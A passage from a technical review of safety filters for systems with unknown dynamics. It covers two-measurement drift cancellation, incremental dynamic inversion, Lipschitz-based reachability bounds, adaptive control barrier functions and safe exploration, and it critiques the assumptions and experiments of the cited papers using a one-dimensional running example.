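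Switching at a threshold causes a subtler problem. With continuous measurement, the corrected action would lift φ above θ, the nominal action would immediately push it back, and the controller would switch infinitely often. The proof assumes finitely many jumps in any finite time, so it does not strictly cover a nominal controller that keeps pushing outward. A digital controller avoids infinite switching by holding each action for a while, and the state then oscillates in a narrow band. *Variable-Step Time-Delay Control for Proactive Aperiodic Spacecraft Attitude Control* (2026) describes the same effect of sampling in a related type of controller.

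### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem requires as many independent inputs as state variables. The bicycle that Ray and colleagues use to illustrate their assumptions has two state variables but only one action, so it doesn't meet this requirement. With fewer inputs, the sum in the proof covers only the directions that actions can reach. If these account for half of ‖∇φ‖², the printed rule is guaranteed to cancel only half of the decline in φ at each step.

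Dividing by the reachable part of ‖∇φ‖² in the formula for α would restore the guarantee wherever that part is not zero, but it is zero for many ordinary constraints. For example, braking changes a car's speed at once but changes its distance from the next car only through the speed, so no action has an immediate effect on a barrier function of distance alone. The designer then has to use the function's second derivative. Estimating it with a sensor that reports only position takes three readings and greatly amplifies their errors. With readings accurate to 0.00001 every 0.25 milliseconds, the estimated acceleration could be off by 640.

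The sign of the input matrix matters most. If a fault reversed the actuator's effect in the running example, so that g = −1, the correction with Γ = 4 would raise the outward speed from 0.1 to 0.5, and the next correction would multiply it by five again. The method handles any change in the drift, however sudden, but it cannot detect a reversal in the actuator's effect.

The theorem also assumes exact velocities, actuators of unlimited strength, and continuous measurement. For limited actuators, Ray and colleagues advise raising θ so that the filter intervenes earlier and a clipped correction is enough. How much earlier it must intervene depends on how strong the drift can get, so a bound on the drift is needed again. With a digital controller, the state also moves between measurements, so the sampling limits from the previous section still apply.

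Under these assumptions, the correction needs two measurements regardless of the system's dimension, whereas identifying an unknown linear system with d state variables takes at least d samples. But each of the two measurements must include all the state variables.

### The same cancellation in older controllers

Engineers have used measured rates of change in place of a drift model for decades, though mostly to follow a desired path and not to stay inside a safe set. In aerospace the technique is called incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion, and Acquatella, van Ekeren and Chu (2017), in *PI(D) tuning for Flight Control Systems via Incremental Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion*, trace it to work from the late 1990s. Its control law is

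u = u_last + (v − ẋ⁻)/ḡ,

where v is the desired rate of change and ḡ is an estimate of the input matrix. With ḡ = 1 and v = −3ẋ⁻, this is the correction with Γ = 4. The new element in the method of Ray and colleagues is how it picks v: from a barrier inequality that allows for errors in the singular values, with a proof of forward invariance.

Acquatella and colleagues show that the law is equivalent to time-delay control, which robotics researchers developed separately. Time-delay control assumes that the unknown terms are the same now as they were a moment ago. They also show that the sampled form of the law is a proportional-integral controller, a type used throughout industry that combines the current error with the accumulated error. The proportional gain is 1/(ḡT), where T is the sampling interval. In the running example the gain is 4,000, so a measurement error of 0.00001 changes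 the action by 0.04.

A third version comes from Michel Fliess and Cédric Join. Fliess and Join (2013), in *Model-free control*, replace the whole system by an ultra-local model,

dy/dt = F + bu,

which has to hold only for a short time. Here y is the measured output, and F lumps together the drift, the disturbances and any error in b. The practitioner chooses the constant b by trial and error so that bu and dy/dt have a similar size. The simplest way to update F, described in *Model-Free Control Design Procedure Applied to Lateral Vehicle Control* (2023), is to subtract b times the last action from the measured derivative. This is again the same cancellation.

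### Noise, delay and slow actuators

As calculated in the first section, readings accurate to 0.00001 and taken 0.25 milliseconds apart can make the estimated velocity wrong by up to 0.08. In the running example the true velocity is 0.1, so the estimate can be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.18. If it is 0.02, a correction with Γ = 4 subtracts only 0.08, and the state keeps moving outward. If it is 0.18, the correction subtracts 0.72, and the state moves inward at 0.62.

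Taking the measurements further apart reduces this error but gives the velocity more time to change, which adds a second error. For the nominal motion in the example, the two errors balance at a spacing of about 28 milliseconds, where the total error is only 0.0014. The state leaves the safe set after one millisecond, so the controller cannot wait 28 milliseconds.

Averaging over many readings is another option. *Model-Free Predictive Control* (2025) gives the estimate that users of ultra-local models rely on today:

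F = −(6/T³) ∫ [(T − 2s)y(s) + b s(T − s)u(s)] ds,

where s runs from 0 to T over the most recent window. The weight T − 2s is positive in the first half of the window and negative in the second, so the integral compares the later outputs with the earlier ones. Any constant sensor offset cancels. With 100 readings in the window and independent errors, the typical error in F is about a quarter of the error from using only the first and last readings. But the formula treats F as constant during the window, and Fliess and Join note that the right window length depends on both the sampling rate and the noise. Against errors that conspire in the worst way it gives no improvement at all, so it helps typical performance more than it helps a zero-violation proof.

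Delay can harm the correction more than noise does. *Stability and Performance Analysis for SISO Incremental Flight Control* (2020) reports that incremental inversion is very sensitive to sensor delays, and also lists noise filtering and actuator dynamics as difficulties. Filtering causes trouble because smoothing the velocity also delays it. The correction adds a change to the last action, u_last, and if the velocity corresponds to an earlier action, the subtraction no longer removes the drift.

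Slow actuators have a similar effect. Flight controllers take u_last from a sensor on the actuator instead of from the last command, since the two can differ. Acquatella and colleagues simulate a launch vehicle whose actuator has a time constant of 10 milliseconds. With such an actuator in the running example, a single command of −0.5997 would take 2.9 milliseconds to stop the outward motion, but the state would leave the safe set after about 1.35 milliseconds.

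### Margins for estimation errors

If the velocity error has a known bound, the controller can add a margin to compensate for it. In the running example, it can subtract the measured velocity plus 0.08. The true velocity afterwards lies between 0 and −0.16 for any error within the bound, so the state does not move outward at that moment.

Autenrieb and Shin (2024), in *Sensor-Based Safety-Critical Control Using an Incremental Control Barrier Function Formulation*, build such margins into the barrier inequality. They measure the output and its derivative, treat the effect of a small change of action as known, and bound the remaining error, which shrinks with the sampling interval. Because they apply the inequality throughout the safe set, the filter can slow the state gradually instead of switching at a threshold. They test the method in simulation on a one-dimensional system with periodic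 sensor errors and on a hypersonic glide vehicle. However, the margin for sensor errors in their printed condition depends on the error in the output but has no term for the error in the derivative, which is the larger problem in the running example. They also omit the proof.

Other filters use a disturbance observer, a calculation that runs alongside the system and adjusts its estimate of the unknown term until predicted and measured motion agree. It is less sensitive to noise than a difference between two readings, but its estimate takes time to converge. *Dynamic Constraint Reconstruction Based Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2026) proves that a robot arm stays within its joint limits only after the observer's error has fallen below a fixed bound. *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026) avoids this delay with an error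 bound that holds from the start and changes over time, but the designer must supply a bound on the initial error. In effect, the designer must know roughly how large the disturbance is before measuring it, which the two-measurement method does not require.

A margin can also be computed from data. In *Model-Free Based Computations of Recursive Control Barrier Function*, Michel, de Castro and colleagues (2026) fit both F and b of an ultra-local model online. They set the margin from the mean and standard deviation of the model's recent errors, and in two of three versions they enlarge it near the boundary. The designer no longer has to know the input matrix, but the actions must vary enough to separate b from F. Recent errors also do not limit the next one. If they have been small for a long time, the margin is small too, and a sudden fault can cause an error that exceeds it before the mean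 and standard deviation adjust. Their evidence so far is a simulation of adaptive cruise control.

### Tests a ten-thousandth from the boundary

Ray and colleagues compared their filter with five adaptive methods on the running example. Three use barrier functions with estimated parameters, one keeps a shrinking set of models consistent with the data, and one trains a Bayesian neural network. The runs covered a quarter of a second, or 1,000 sampling intervals. The new filter kept the state safe throughout when it started at 0.1999, including the period before the other methods had enough data to act safely. When the state started at 0.25, the filter quickly returned it to the safe set.

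The test meets nearly every assumption of the theorem. The input matrix is exactly 1, and the description mentions neither sensor noise nor actuator limits. The starting point also favors a method that does not have to learn first. Had the test started from 0.1, even the slowest of the five methods would have had time to update its model many times. A method with a wide enough initial bound on the drift could also have been safe from the first action. So the result shows what two measurements can do in a sudden emergency, but it is weak evidence about which method is best over a longer run.

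### Overriding the actions of a learner

The filter works with any nominal controller, including a policy that is still learning. Ray and colleagues combine it with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. The policy is a neural network with weights w that gives each action a the probability density π_w(a|s) in state s. After every episode, the algorithm adjusts the weights, making the sampled actions more likely if the total reward was high.

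With the filter in place, the network samples an action a_n at step n, but the system may receive a different action u_n. The algorithm estimates the gradient of the expected reward as

R Σ ∇_w ln π_w(a_n|s_n),

where R is the total discounted reward of the episode. The reward comes from the executed actions, but the probabilities are those of the sampled ones.

The mismatch does not bias the estimate, because the filter can be treated mathematically as part of the environment. The probability of an episode is a product with three factors for each step: the density of the sampled action, the probability that the filter turns it into u_n, and the probability that u_n leads to the next state. The second factor is always 1 because the filter follows a fixed rule, and the third depends on the physical system. Only the first contains w, so the gradient of the logarithm of the product is the sum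 in the formula.

Whenever the filter overrides the policy, every action the network could have sampled leads to the same executed action and reward. The estimate stays unbiased, but that step adds noise to it and no information about which action would have been better. Training therefore does little to make the policy avoid dangerous actions by itself, and the policy may be unsafe if the filter is removed afterward.

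The proof also does not extend to learners that differentiate through a simulator, since their gradients must pass through the safeguard. In *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a safeguard that moved unsafe actions to the boundary of the safe set blocked the gradient in the direction of the move, which hurt training. Adding a regularization term mostly helped. A smoother safeguard always passed on some gradient, but only a small one for unsafe actions, and it produced clearly worse policies on balancing tasks.

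### The vehicle experiment

Ray and colleagues tested the combination on a simulated vehicle that had to learn a 90-degree right turn. They compared it with plain REINFORCE and with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits expected cost. Each algorithm trained for 500 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, and the team averaged the results over 10 runs.

In the reported experiments, the filtered learner never violated the constraint, while plain REINFORCE violated it very often and CPO sometimes did. After about 400 episodes, plain REINFORCE needed 47 to 50 steps for the turn, and the filtered version converged at a similar rate. CPO learned within 100 to 150 episodes, but its final policy took about 80 steps.

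The theorem does not cover this vehicle, which has four state variables and a single action, the steering angle. A filter could still work here, because the barrier function depends only on sideways velocity and rate of turning, and steering affects both directly. The larger difficulty is the barrier function itself, which the paper prints as

φ = 200 − 4(r − 50π)² − 0.001(V_y − 2.5)²,

with r the rate of turning and V_y the sideways velocity. All state variables start at zero, where φ is about −98,500, so every run would begin far outside the safe set. The threshold θ is 500, although φ can never exceed 200.

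The vehicle could not reach the safe set. It would have to turn at a rate of at least 150, and with the printed parameters full steering cannot sustain a rate above about 60. The filter would therefore override every action, and REINFORCE would have nothing to learn from. CPO's task would also be impossible, because its limit on the total discounted cost is 0.01 and the first step alone would add 0.1.

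These settings cannot have produced the reported zero violations. The code may have used other values, or the team may have measured safety differently. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the experiment is weak evidence that the filter keeps a learner safe, though the proof about the gradient does not depend on the experiment.

### Hardware tests of related methods

Ray and colleagues tested only in simulation. Some related filters have run on real machines, although each replaces the missing data with different prior knowledge.

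Shen, Kim and Sloth (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control*, tested a barrier filter without a dynamics model on a UR5e, an industrial robot arm. The filter sends velocity commands to the arm's built-in controller and, instead of cancelling the drift, relies on that controller to follow them with an error that shrinks exponentially. A neural network estimates from data how fast the error shrinks, and the filter allows for a small rate of exceptions, so the guarantee is probabilistic.

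AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026), in *LBA-CBF*, tested a filter that is closer to the two-measurement idea on a small quadrotor and a model race car. The filter starts with a large bank of candidate models, each with different values for unknown quantities such as wind or tire friction. At every step, it ranks the models by how well they would have predicted the last few state transitions. It then requires the barrier inequality to hold for every model whose error is within a set tolerance of the lowest error. Old data drop out of the ranking after a few steps, so the filter can adapt quickly to a sudden change.

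The quadrotor used only the last three transitions, at 50 control steps per second, to choose among 250,000 combinations of horizontal forces. In eight flights past an obstacle, with a fan blowing the vehicle toward it, the adaptive filter had no violations, while the same filter with a fixed model had violations in six of eight. The adaptive filter also kept the vehicle safe while a weight swung from it on a rope, and after the team cut the rope in flight. With the adaptive filter and 10,000 candidate models, the race car completed six laps on slippery plastic tires and five on rubber ones, but it crashed on both with the fixed model.

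AL-Sunni and colleagues compared the method with a disturbance observer only in simulation. A quadrotor with an unknown payload had to fly between obstacles while the wind reversed abruptly. The new filter succeeded from all 26 starting points, and the observer-based filter from 62 percent. With its settings, the observer would take about 70 milliseconds to remove 90 percent of an initial error. It also treated the payload as an additional force, although the extra mass changes the input matrix, because a heavier vehicle responds less to its rotors. But whenever an adaptive baseline collided, its filter had already failed to find an action that satisfied all constraints, and the software had fallen back on the unsafe nominal command. Part of the gap may therefore come from that fallback and not from the estimates.

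In the simulations, a window of one transition (two measurements) made the ranking depend on a single noisy observation. A longer window averages out noise but keeps data from before a change, so the quadrotor's window of three transitions is a compromise.

The safety proof for this filter requires that at least one model in the bank give predictions about the barrier that are no more optimistic than reality, and that the tolerance be large enough to keep that model in use. Nobody can check the second condition during operation, and AL-Sunni and colleagues chose the tolerance by experiment. On both machines they set it to zero, so the filter used only the best-fitting model. The proof then applies only if that model's predictions are not too optimistic.

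## Bounding the next state from one short trajectory

The two-measurement correction discards every sample except the latest. A controller that also knows a Lipschitz constant can keep using older samples, because the constant limits how much the drift can differ between a measured state and any other state. Control engineers call this way of shrinking the uncertainty set "set-membership estimation." If the constant and the limits on measurement error are correct, the set certainly contains the true drift, whereas the error bars of a Gaussian process are probabilistic.

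### Intersecting the intervals

Suppose the designer knows the input matrix, so that subtracting the action's effect from a measured velocity gives the drift. If the drift at state xᵢ is fᵢ and L is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, the drift at any other state x satisfies

f(x) ∈ ⋂ᵢ [fᵢ − L|x − xᵢ|, fᵢ + L|x − xᵢ|].

Each measurement gives one interval, which widens with distance, and the drift must lie in all of them at once.

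In the running example, suppose the designer knows that L is at most 2 (the true value is 1.5). A measurement at x = 0.10 gives a drift of 0.15. The drift at x = 0.19, which is 0.09 away, must therefore lie between −0.03 and 0.33, so the controller needs an action of −0.33 to rule out outward motion. A second measurement, at x = 0.17, gives 0.255 and narrows the range at 0.19 to between 0.215 and 0.295. An action of −0.295 is now enough, close to the −0.285 that the true drift requires.

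Here the closer measurement alone determines the interval. A more distant sample narrows it only if the drift changed at nearly the maximum rate between the two samples. The nearest-neighbor stabilizer described earlier also relies on the closest sample, but it uses the value as an estimate without an error bound.

Measurement errors widen every interval. If each velocity reading can be off by up to 0.08, the action at 0.19 must be −0.375 instead of −0.295 when the reading at 0.17 is exact. Repeated readings can help because the drift must lie in all of their intervals. If one reading at 0.17 were 0.08 too high and another 0.08 too low, only the true value would lie in both intervals.

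This method cannot protect the controller until it has measured one velocity, which takes two readings of the state, so protection starts as early as with the two-measurement correction. The bound is then tight near the sample, where one exact velocity at 0.1999 confines the drift at the boundary to within 0.0002. The Lipschitz constant also limits what can happen before the next reading.

### From intervals to the next state

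DaTaReach is an algorithm that carries these intervals forward in time. It first appeared in *On-The-Fly Control of Unknown Smooth Systems from Limited Data* (Djeumou, Vinod and colleagues, 2020), which assumes exact measurements. In *On-The-Fly Control of Unknown Systems* (Djeumou, Vinod and colleagues, 2020), the same team added bounded measurement errors and an explicit limit on the time step. The system is control-affine, and both the drift and the input matrix are unknown. The inputs are a single trajectory of states, velocities and actions, a Lipschitz bound for every entry of the drift and the input matrix, and bounds on the measurement errors. The algorithm works as follows:

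1. For each sample, find intervals that contain the drift and the input matrix at that state. Go through the samples repeatedly until no interval shrinks any further.
2. Use the Lipschitz bounds to extend these intervals to other states.
3. Find a rough region that the state cannot leave during the next time step.
4. Use the velocities possible in that region to compute a tighter set that contains every possible next state.
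5. Repeat from that set to predict further ahead.

Going through the samples repeatedly helps because one measured velocity is not enough to separate the drift from the effect of the action. Suppose the designer of the running example knows only that g is a constant between 0.5 and 2. At x = 0.10, with an action of −0.10, the velocity is 0.05, so the drift could be anything from 0.10 to 0.25. A later measurement at x = 0.17 with no action gives a drift of exactly 0.255. By the Lipschitz bound, the drift at 0.10 is then at least 0.115. When the algorithm returns to the first measurement, it can use this new bound to conclude that g is at least 0.65.

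To make the recorded actions varied enough, Djeumou and colleagues suggest trying no action and then each input on its own. With m inputs, that takes m + 1 velocity measurements in roughly the same place.

In the running example with g = 1 known, the state is at 0.19 and the controller holds an action of −0.295 for 0.1 seconds. The initial velocity is between −0.08 and 0. A formula based on the Lipschitz bound shows that the state must stay between 0.18 and 0.20 during the step. DaTaReach then uses the velocities possible in that region to bound the state at the end of the step between 0.181 and 0.191. The true next state is 0.189.

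The formula works only if the time step is short enough. For one state variable and a known constant input matrix, the step must be shorter than 1/L, which is half a second here because L = 2. Long predictions also lose precision quickly, because at this L existing uncertainty about the state can grow by a factor of 7.4 per second, and each new step adds more.

### Knowledge that replaces samples

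Djeumou and colleagues let the designer add several kinds of side information:

- limits on the size of the drift or the input matrix in some region
- limits on their slopes, such as knowing that the drift never decreases
- knowledge that some state variables have no direct effect on others
- algebraic constraints that the state always satisfies
- known terms of the equations, usually from elementary physics

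Knowing which variables have no effect can be especially useful. For example, a unicycle's motion depends on its heading but not on its position, so a measurement taken far away with the same heading is as informative as one taken at the current position.

The running example shows that not all knowledge makes the controller less cautious. The table gives the range of possible drifts at x = 0.19 and the weakest action that rules out outward motion:

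| Data and prior knowledge | Possible drift | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement at 0.10, L = 2 | −0.03 to 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Measurements at 0.10 and 0.17, L = 2 | 0.215 to 0.295 | −0.295 |
| Same, and the drift never decreases | 0.255 to 0.295 | −0.295 |
| Same measurements, and the drift is 1.2x plus an unknown term with L = 0.5 | 0.269 to 0.289 | −0.289 |

Knowing that the drift never decreases halves the range. However, this rules out only weak drifts, and the action still has to allow for the strongest. A partly correct physical model narrows the range at both ends.

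### Control within the bounds and lasting safety

The companion algorithm, DaTaControl, uses the predicted set to choose an action. The designer supplies a function to minimize, such as the squared distance from a target, which depends on the current state, the action and the next state. The next state is unknown, so DaTaControl replaces it with the predicted set, simplified so that its limits depend linearly on the action. This gives a convex optimization problem, which a computer can solve quickly and reliably.

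Djeumou and colleagues give two versions of this problem. The optimistic version minimizes the lowest cost of any state in the set, and the idealistic version treats one point in the set as the true next state. They prove that, for quadratic costs, the gap between the chosen action's cost and the optimum shrinks as the set narrows.

Neither the idealistic nor the optimistic version protects against the worst case. Suppose the task is to hold the running example at 0.19 when the drift could be anywhere from 0.215 to 0.295. The idealistic version, using the midpoint, applies an action of about −0.255, and the state moves outward at 0.03. In the optimistic version, any action from −0.295 to −0.215 looks perfect, because each would hold the state still for some possible drift. Djeumou and colleagues mention a possible pessimistic version but do not develop it. Even that version minimizes the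 worst-case cost, whereas a safety filter would need a hard constraint that every state in the predicted set be safe.

Such a constraint would still cover only the next step. As explained earlier, an actuator limited to 0.2 cannot keep the state inside the safe set once it has passed 0.133. A one-step check at 0.15 would still pass, because full inward action is certain to keep the state inside for the next 0.1 seconds. Accurate bounds on the next state therefore guarantee lasting safety only when combined with a set in which a safe action always exists, such as one defined by a barrier function that accounts for the actuator limits.

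### What the experiments measured

Djeumou and colleagues tested DaTaControl in simulation on a unicycle, a quadrotor and an aircraft with a damaged stabilizer. Each run began with ten samples from random actions, which lasted one second for the unicycle and a tenth of a second for the others. The random actions moved the unicycle away from its target. The controllers then had to bring each system to a target position, speed, height or pitch angle, with no obstacle to avoid, so the experiments measure performance, not safety.

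The competing methods included SINDYc, which fits a short equation to the data; DeePC, which plans directly from recorded trajectories; and a method based on Gaussian processes. DaTaControl drove the unicycle to the origin in fewer steps than any of them, while SINDYc got stuck near the origin. On the quadrotor, SINDYc and the Gaussian-process method failed to reach the target speed and height. SINDYc and DeePC also failed on the damaged aircraft when the measurements were noisy.

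Djeumou and colleagues also report that DaTaControl was three to five orders of magnitude faster than the competing methods in general, and two orders faster than DeePC on a linear version of the aircraft. It is fast because each decision takes little computation. By their formula, a quadrotor with six state variables, two inputs and ten samples needs about 6,000 arithmetic operations per decision, excluding the final optimization, and each further sample adds 342. An ordinary processor can do this in well under a millisecond, so a method of this kind could keep up even with the running example.

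The Lipschitz bounds are a weaker part of the tests. Djeumou and colleagues call them loose, but the unicycle's main bound of 1.1 is only 10 percent above the true value of 1. They use 0.9 for the direction of the quadrotor's thrust, where the true value is 0.8. Someone facing a newly damaged aircraft would rarely know these values so precisely.

### When the constant is too low

Suppose the designer of the running example guesses L = 1 instead of 1.5 or more. With only the measurement at 0.17, the drift at 0.19 appears to be at most 0.275, so the controller applies −0.275 and the state moves outward at 0.01. Adding the measurement at 0.10 narrows the estimated drift at 0.19 to between 0.235 and 0.24, where the two intervals overlap. This estimate looks precise but excludes the true value of 0.285, and an action of −0.24 lets the state move outward faster, at 0.045.

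Between 0.10 and 0.17 the measured drift rises by 0.105, a slope of 1.5, which is impossible for a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1. The algorithm would therefore find an empty intersection at 0.17. An implementation should treat an empty intersection as proof that a bound is wrong, rather than keep the last nonempty interval.

If the drift becomes steep where nobody has measured it, as the forces on a wing can during a stall, there may be no warning. Suppose the drift is 1.5x up to 0.17 and then rises with a slope of 10. Both measurements are unchanged and fit L = 2, so the controller again applies −0.295 at 0.19. But the drift there is now 0.455, so the state moves outward at 0.16.

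Estimating the Lipschitz constant L from the same trajectory does not solve this problem. With exact data, the steepest slope between two samples is a lower bound on L, but safety requires an upper bound. Noise also makes the estimate unreliable. If each velocity can be off by 0.08, the measured slope between 0.10 and 0.17 could be anything from −0.8 to 3.8. Djeumou and colleagues accept that estimating the bounds from data weakens some of their guarantees.

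Choosing a large constant and keeping the samples close is safer. With L = 10, the measurement at 0.17 requires an action of −0.455 at 0.19, just enough to counter the steep drift. At a distance of 0.001 from the latest sample, the same constant adds only 0.01 to the required action. A fast sensor therefore makes a cautious constant practical, provided its velocity estimates remain accurate at short intervals.

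### Which states are certainly within reach

DaTaReach encloses every state the system might reach. In an emergency, a controller may also need to know which states it can certainly reach. In *Guaranteed Reachability for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, Ornik (2019) gives the example of a pilot who must choose a diversion airport after damage has changed how the aircraft flies. The controller knows only the drift and input matrix at one state, x = 0, and the Lipschitz bounds L_f and L_G.

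In the basic version, there are as many independent inputs as state variables, and the action is a vector of length at most 1. Let b be the speed that the weakest combination of inputs can add at the known state. At a distance r from there, the system can certainly produce every velocity within

b − (L_f + L_G)r

of the known drift f(0), whichever consistent dynamics are true. The guaranteed range of velocities shrinks with distance and vanishes at r = b/(L_f + L_G), beyond which the one known state gives no useful information about control. Ornik then replaces the unknown system with a known one that has only these guaranteed velocities. Every state that this slower system can reach within the region is also within reach of the real one.

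One of Ornik's examples has a single state variable, no drift at the known state, b = 0.5, L_f = 0.1 and L_G = 0.7. After one time unit, the guaranteed states run from −0.34 to 0.34, while the states actually reachable run from −0.38 to 0.62. The guaranteed range cannot be larger without more knowledge of the system, because for each end of the range, some system that fits what is known cannot go further.

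The guarantee means that every possible system has a suitable action, but that action may differ between systems, so the controller has to learn the local dynamics as it runs. *Online Learning and Control Synthesis for Reachable Paths of Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (Meng, Shafa and colleagues, 2024) describes a controller that does this in short cycles. In each cycle, it applies m + 1 slightly different constant actions, where m is the number of inputs, and uses the resulting motion to estimate the effect of any other action. It then steers toward a waypoint that moves along a straight line to the target. Under the paper's conditions on cycle length, the system eventually comes within 2r of the target, where r depends on the settings.

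In the simulation, a quadrotor is spinning after a collision, and its pitch and roll dynamics are unknown. In four settings, r was 0.18, 1.11, 3.48 and 18.83 radians per second. The guarantee is empty in the slowest setting because the guaranteed control authority can change the rotation by only about 22 radians per second in the quarter of a second considered, which is less than the permitted error of 37.7 radians per second.

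The most precise setting requires a new action every 0.1 milliseconds. The actions within a cycle differ so little that the sensor would have to resolve changes of about 0.00006 radians per second. The proof assumes exact measurements, and ordinary sensor noise would hide changes this small.

A system that reaches its target may still leave the safe set on the way. A designer can check that the planned path avoids obstacles, but must leave room for the system to stray from it.

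### Barrier constraints between samples

A digital controller must choose an action that remains safe until the next measurement. Niu, Zhang and Clark, in *Safety-Critical Control Synthesis for Unknown Sampled-Data Systems via Control Barrier Functions*, address this problem when the dynamics are unknown. They assume known Lipschitz constants and a bound on the system's speed. The controller uses earlier samples from inside the safe set to bound the current velocity under each candidate action. It then tests the barrier inequality with two margins subtracted, one for how far the state could move before the next sample and one for how much the gradient of the barrier function h could change during that move.

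The second margin is far too large. It equals 2L_h times the speed of the system, where L_h is the largest magnitude of the gradient, and it does not shrink with the sampling interval. A fast retreat from the boundary therefore fails the test, and exactly on the boundary only a velocity of zero could pass. In the running example with α(h) = h, the rule at x = 0.19 would permit only velocities between about −0.009 and 0.003, even with instant sampling. The two earlier measurements leave an uncertainty of 0.08 in the drift, so the controller could not certify any action.

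A tighter estimate of the gradient's change would fix this. If the state moves at 0.3 for a quarter of a millisecond, the gradient in the running example changes by less than 0.004, while the margin allows for a change of 20. The designer would need a Lipschitz constant for the gradient, which is easy to calculate because h is known.

Niu and colleagues prove safety for each sampling period in which their optimization problem has a solution. They state the condition for a solution to exist but do not prove that this condition continues to hold. They report that a simulated electric motor stayed within its current limit, using data from 200 random trajectories rather than one short run. However, the constraint as derived rules out every action in this test. With the printed parameters, the bound on how far the state can move in one 0.01-second sampling period exceeds 1. Since h is never above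 1, the resulting margin is always larger than α(h), and the other terms cannot offset the excess. The final formula omits the speed bound from one term, so the software may have accepted actions that the derivation excludes, which makes the simulation weak evidence for the guarantee.

### When only a few numbers are unknown

A Lipschitz bound permits any shape of drift that is not too steep. If the designer knows the shape except for a few coefficients, one measurement can provide information about the drift across the whole state space. Suppose the drift in the running example has the form ax, with a between 0 and 5.

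*Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) introduces a controller for such systems that adjusts its estimate of the unknown coefficients during operation. In this original form, an adaptive barrier function may not decrease at all under the estimated dynamics, which stops the state from approaching the boundary even when that would be safe. *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (2020) relaxes the rule by keeping the state in a slightly smaller set. The proof follows a combined quantity,

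V = h(x) − (a − â)²/(2γ),

where â is the estimate of a, and γ sets how fast it changes. The controller picks actions that satisfy a tightened barrier inequality for â. For the running example, the update rule is dâ/dt = 50γx², which exactly cancels the effect of the estimation error on V. If V starts at zero or above, it never becomes negative, so h cannot become negative either.

This protection needs no samples of the dynamics, because it comes from the known form and the known range of a. The update rule does not contain a measured velocity. In this example the estimate only rises, making the controller more cautious, until it reaches the upper limit of 5.

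The starting value of h must be at least the largest possible value of (a − â)²/(2γ). If the error a − â can be as large as 5, a γ of 17 is enough when starting at x = 0.1. Starting at x = 0.1999, γ must be about 12,500, and the estimate would rise from 0 to 5 within one sampling interval. This close to the boundary, the adaptive controller is practically the same as one that assumes the worst case from the start.

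*Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* makes the controller less cautious by adding set-membership identification, which rules out every coefficient that does not fit the measurements. A velocity measured at x = 0.10 with an error of up to 0.08 narrows the range of a to between 0.7 and 2.3 if the reading is exact. With γ = 17, the region in which the state may move then grows from ±0.103 to ±0.192. *Uncertainty Quantification for Recursive Estimation in Adaptive Safety-Critical Control* (2023) presents using this set of possible values instead of a single estimate as a way to avoid the excessive caution of earlier adaptive methods.

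Later work covers more kinds of uncertainty. *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Control Systems with Uncertainty* (Cohen, Belta and Tron, 2022) allows unknown coefficients in the input matrix as well as the drift. It narrows their ranges using integrals of the recorded motion, which avoids differentiating noisy measurements. *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) covers discrete-time systems and adds bounded disturbances. In *Unmatched Control Barrier Functions* (2022), the safe set can depend on the unknown coefficients, and the controller adjusts γ during operation.

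Like the method of Lew and colleagues, all of these fail if the assumed form is wrong. With the same constant push as in that example, the drift is 1.5x + 0.1. Exact measurements can expose the mistake, because a measurement at x = 0.10 implies a = 2.5 and one at x = 0.17 implies a = 2.09, so no single value of a fits both. But if each reading can be off by 0.08, every value between 1.7 and 2.56 fits both, and these measurements can't show that the form is wrong.

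### Betting on one consistent model

Protecting against every remaining model can be impossible when the initial range is wide, for example because two models may require opposite actions. *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty* (2021) describes a controller that picks one model that fits all the data so far and acts as if that model were nearly correct. When a new measurement rules that model out, the controller picks another.

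A controller that chooses its next model poorly could keep switching between distant models for a long time. If the set of consistent models is convex, choosing well is a form of nested convex body chasing, in which a player sees a sequence of shrinking convex sets and must always move to a point in the current set while keeping the total distance traveled small. In the running example, the sets are intervals of a, starting with 0 to 5, and the controller can always choose the midpoint. When the interval shrinks, its midpoint moves by at most half the length lost. The total movement is therefore at most 2.5, so the model can change by 0.5 or more at most five times.

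A limit on total movement also limits the number of mistakes, meaning steps in which the system misses its performance requirement. The method needs a compact set of candidate models and a controller for each one that tolerates small modeling errors. *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (2026) shows that no strategy has a better worst case for a system with one state variable, large uncertainty about its coefficients, and adversarial disturbances.

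However, even one mistake may be unacceptable when safety requires zero violations. At the upper boundary of the running example, using the midpoint a = 2.5 gives an action of −0.5. If the true value were 4, the drift would be 0.8 and the state would leave the safe set at a rate of 0.3. The next measurement would correct the model, but only after the violation. The cautious action of −1, which is safe for every value in the interval, would have kept the state inside the set.

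## Choosing safe starting points so that few trajectories suffice

The methods in the last two sections must start from whatever state the system is in. Ahmadi and colleagues instead let the experimenter choose each starting state, and study how few trajectories they then need to learn the dynamics without leaving the safe set.

### Starts that are safe under every remaining model

They consider a system in discrete time,

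x(t+1) = f(x(t)),

which either has no control input or runs under a fixed controller. U₀ is the initial uncertainty set, and U_k is what remains of it after k trajectories. A start is safe for T steps if the system stays inside the safe set for the next T steps under every model in U_k. Learning succeeds when the remaining models agree, to within a chosen accuracy, on the next state from every truly safe start.

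Suppose the system is x(t+1) = ax(t), with a between −2 and 2, and the safe set runs from −1 to 1. One step can at most double the state's magnitude, so every start with magnitude up to 0.5 is safe for one step. If the true a is 1.5 and the experimenter starts at 0.5, the system moves to 0.75, which reveals a. The experimenter then knows that starts with magnitude up to about 0.667 are safe for one step. A start at zero is also safe, but it reveals nothing about a because the state stays at zero whatever a is.

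One-step safety also requires someone to stop the system after the step, because the next state from 0.75 would be 1.125, which is outside the safe set. For two steps, only starts up to 0.25 are safe at first, and for an unlimited run, only zero is safe.

Each start takes some effort, such as the work of moving a machine there, and the experimenter always picks the currently safe start that takes the least. This rule may not minimize the total effort, because a start that takes more effort could reveal more about the system. Ahmadi and colleagues leave open how far above the minimum the total can be.

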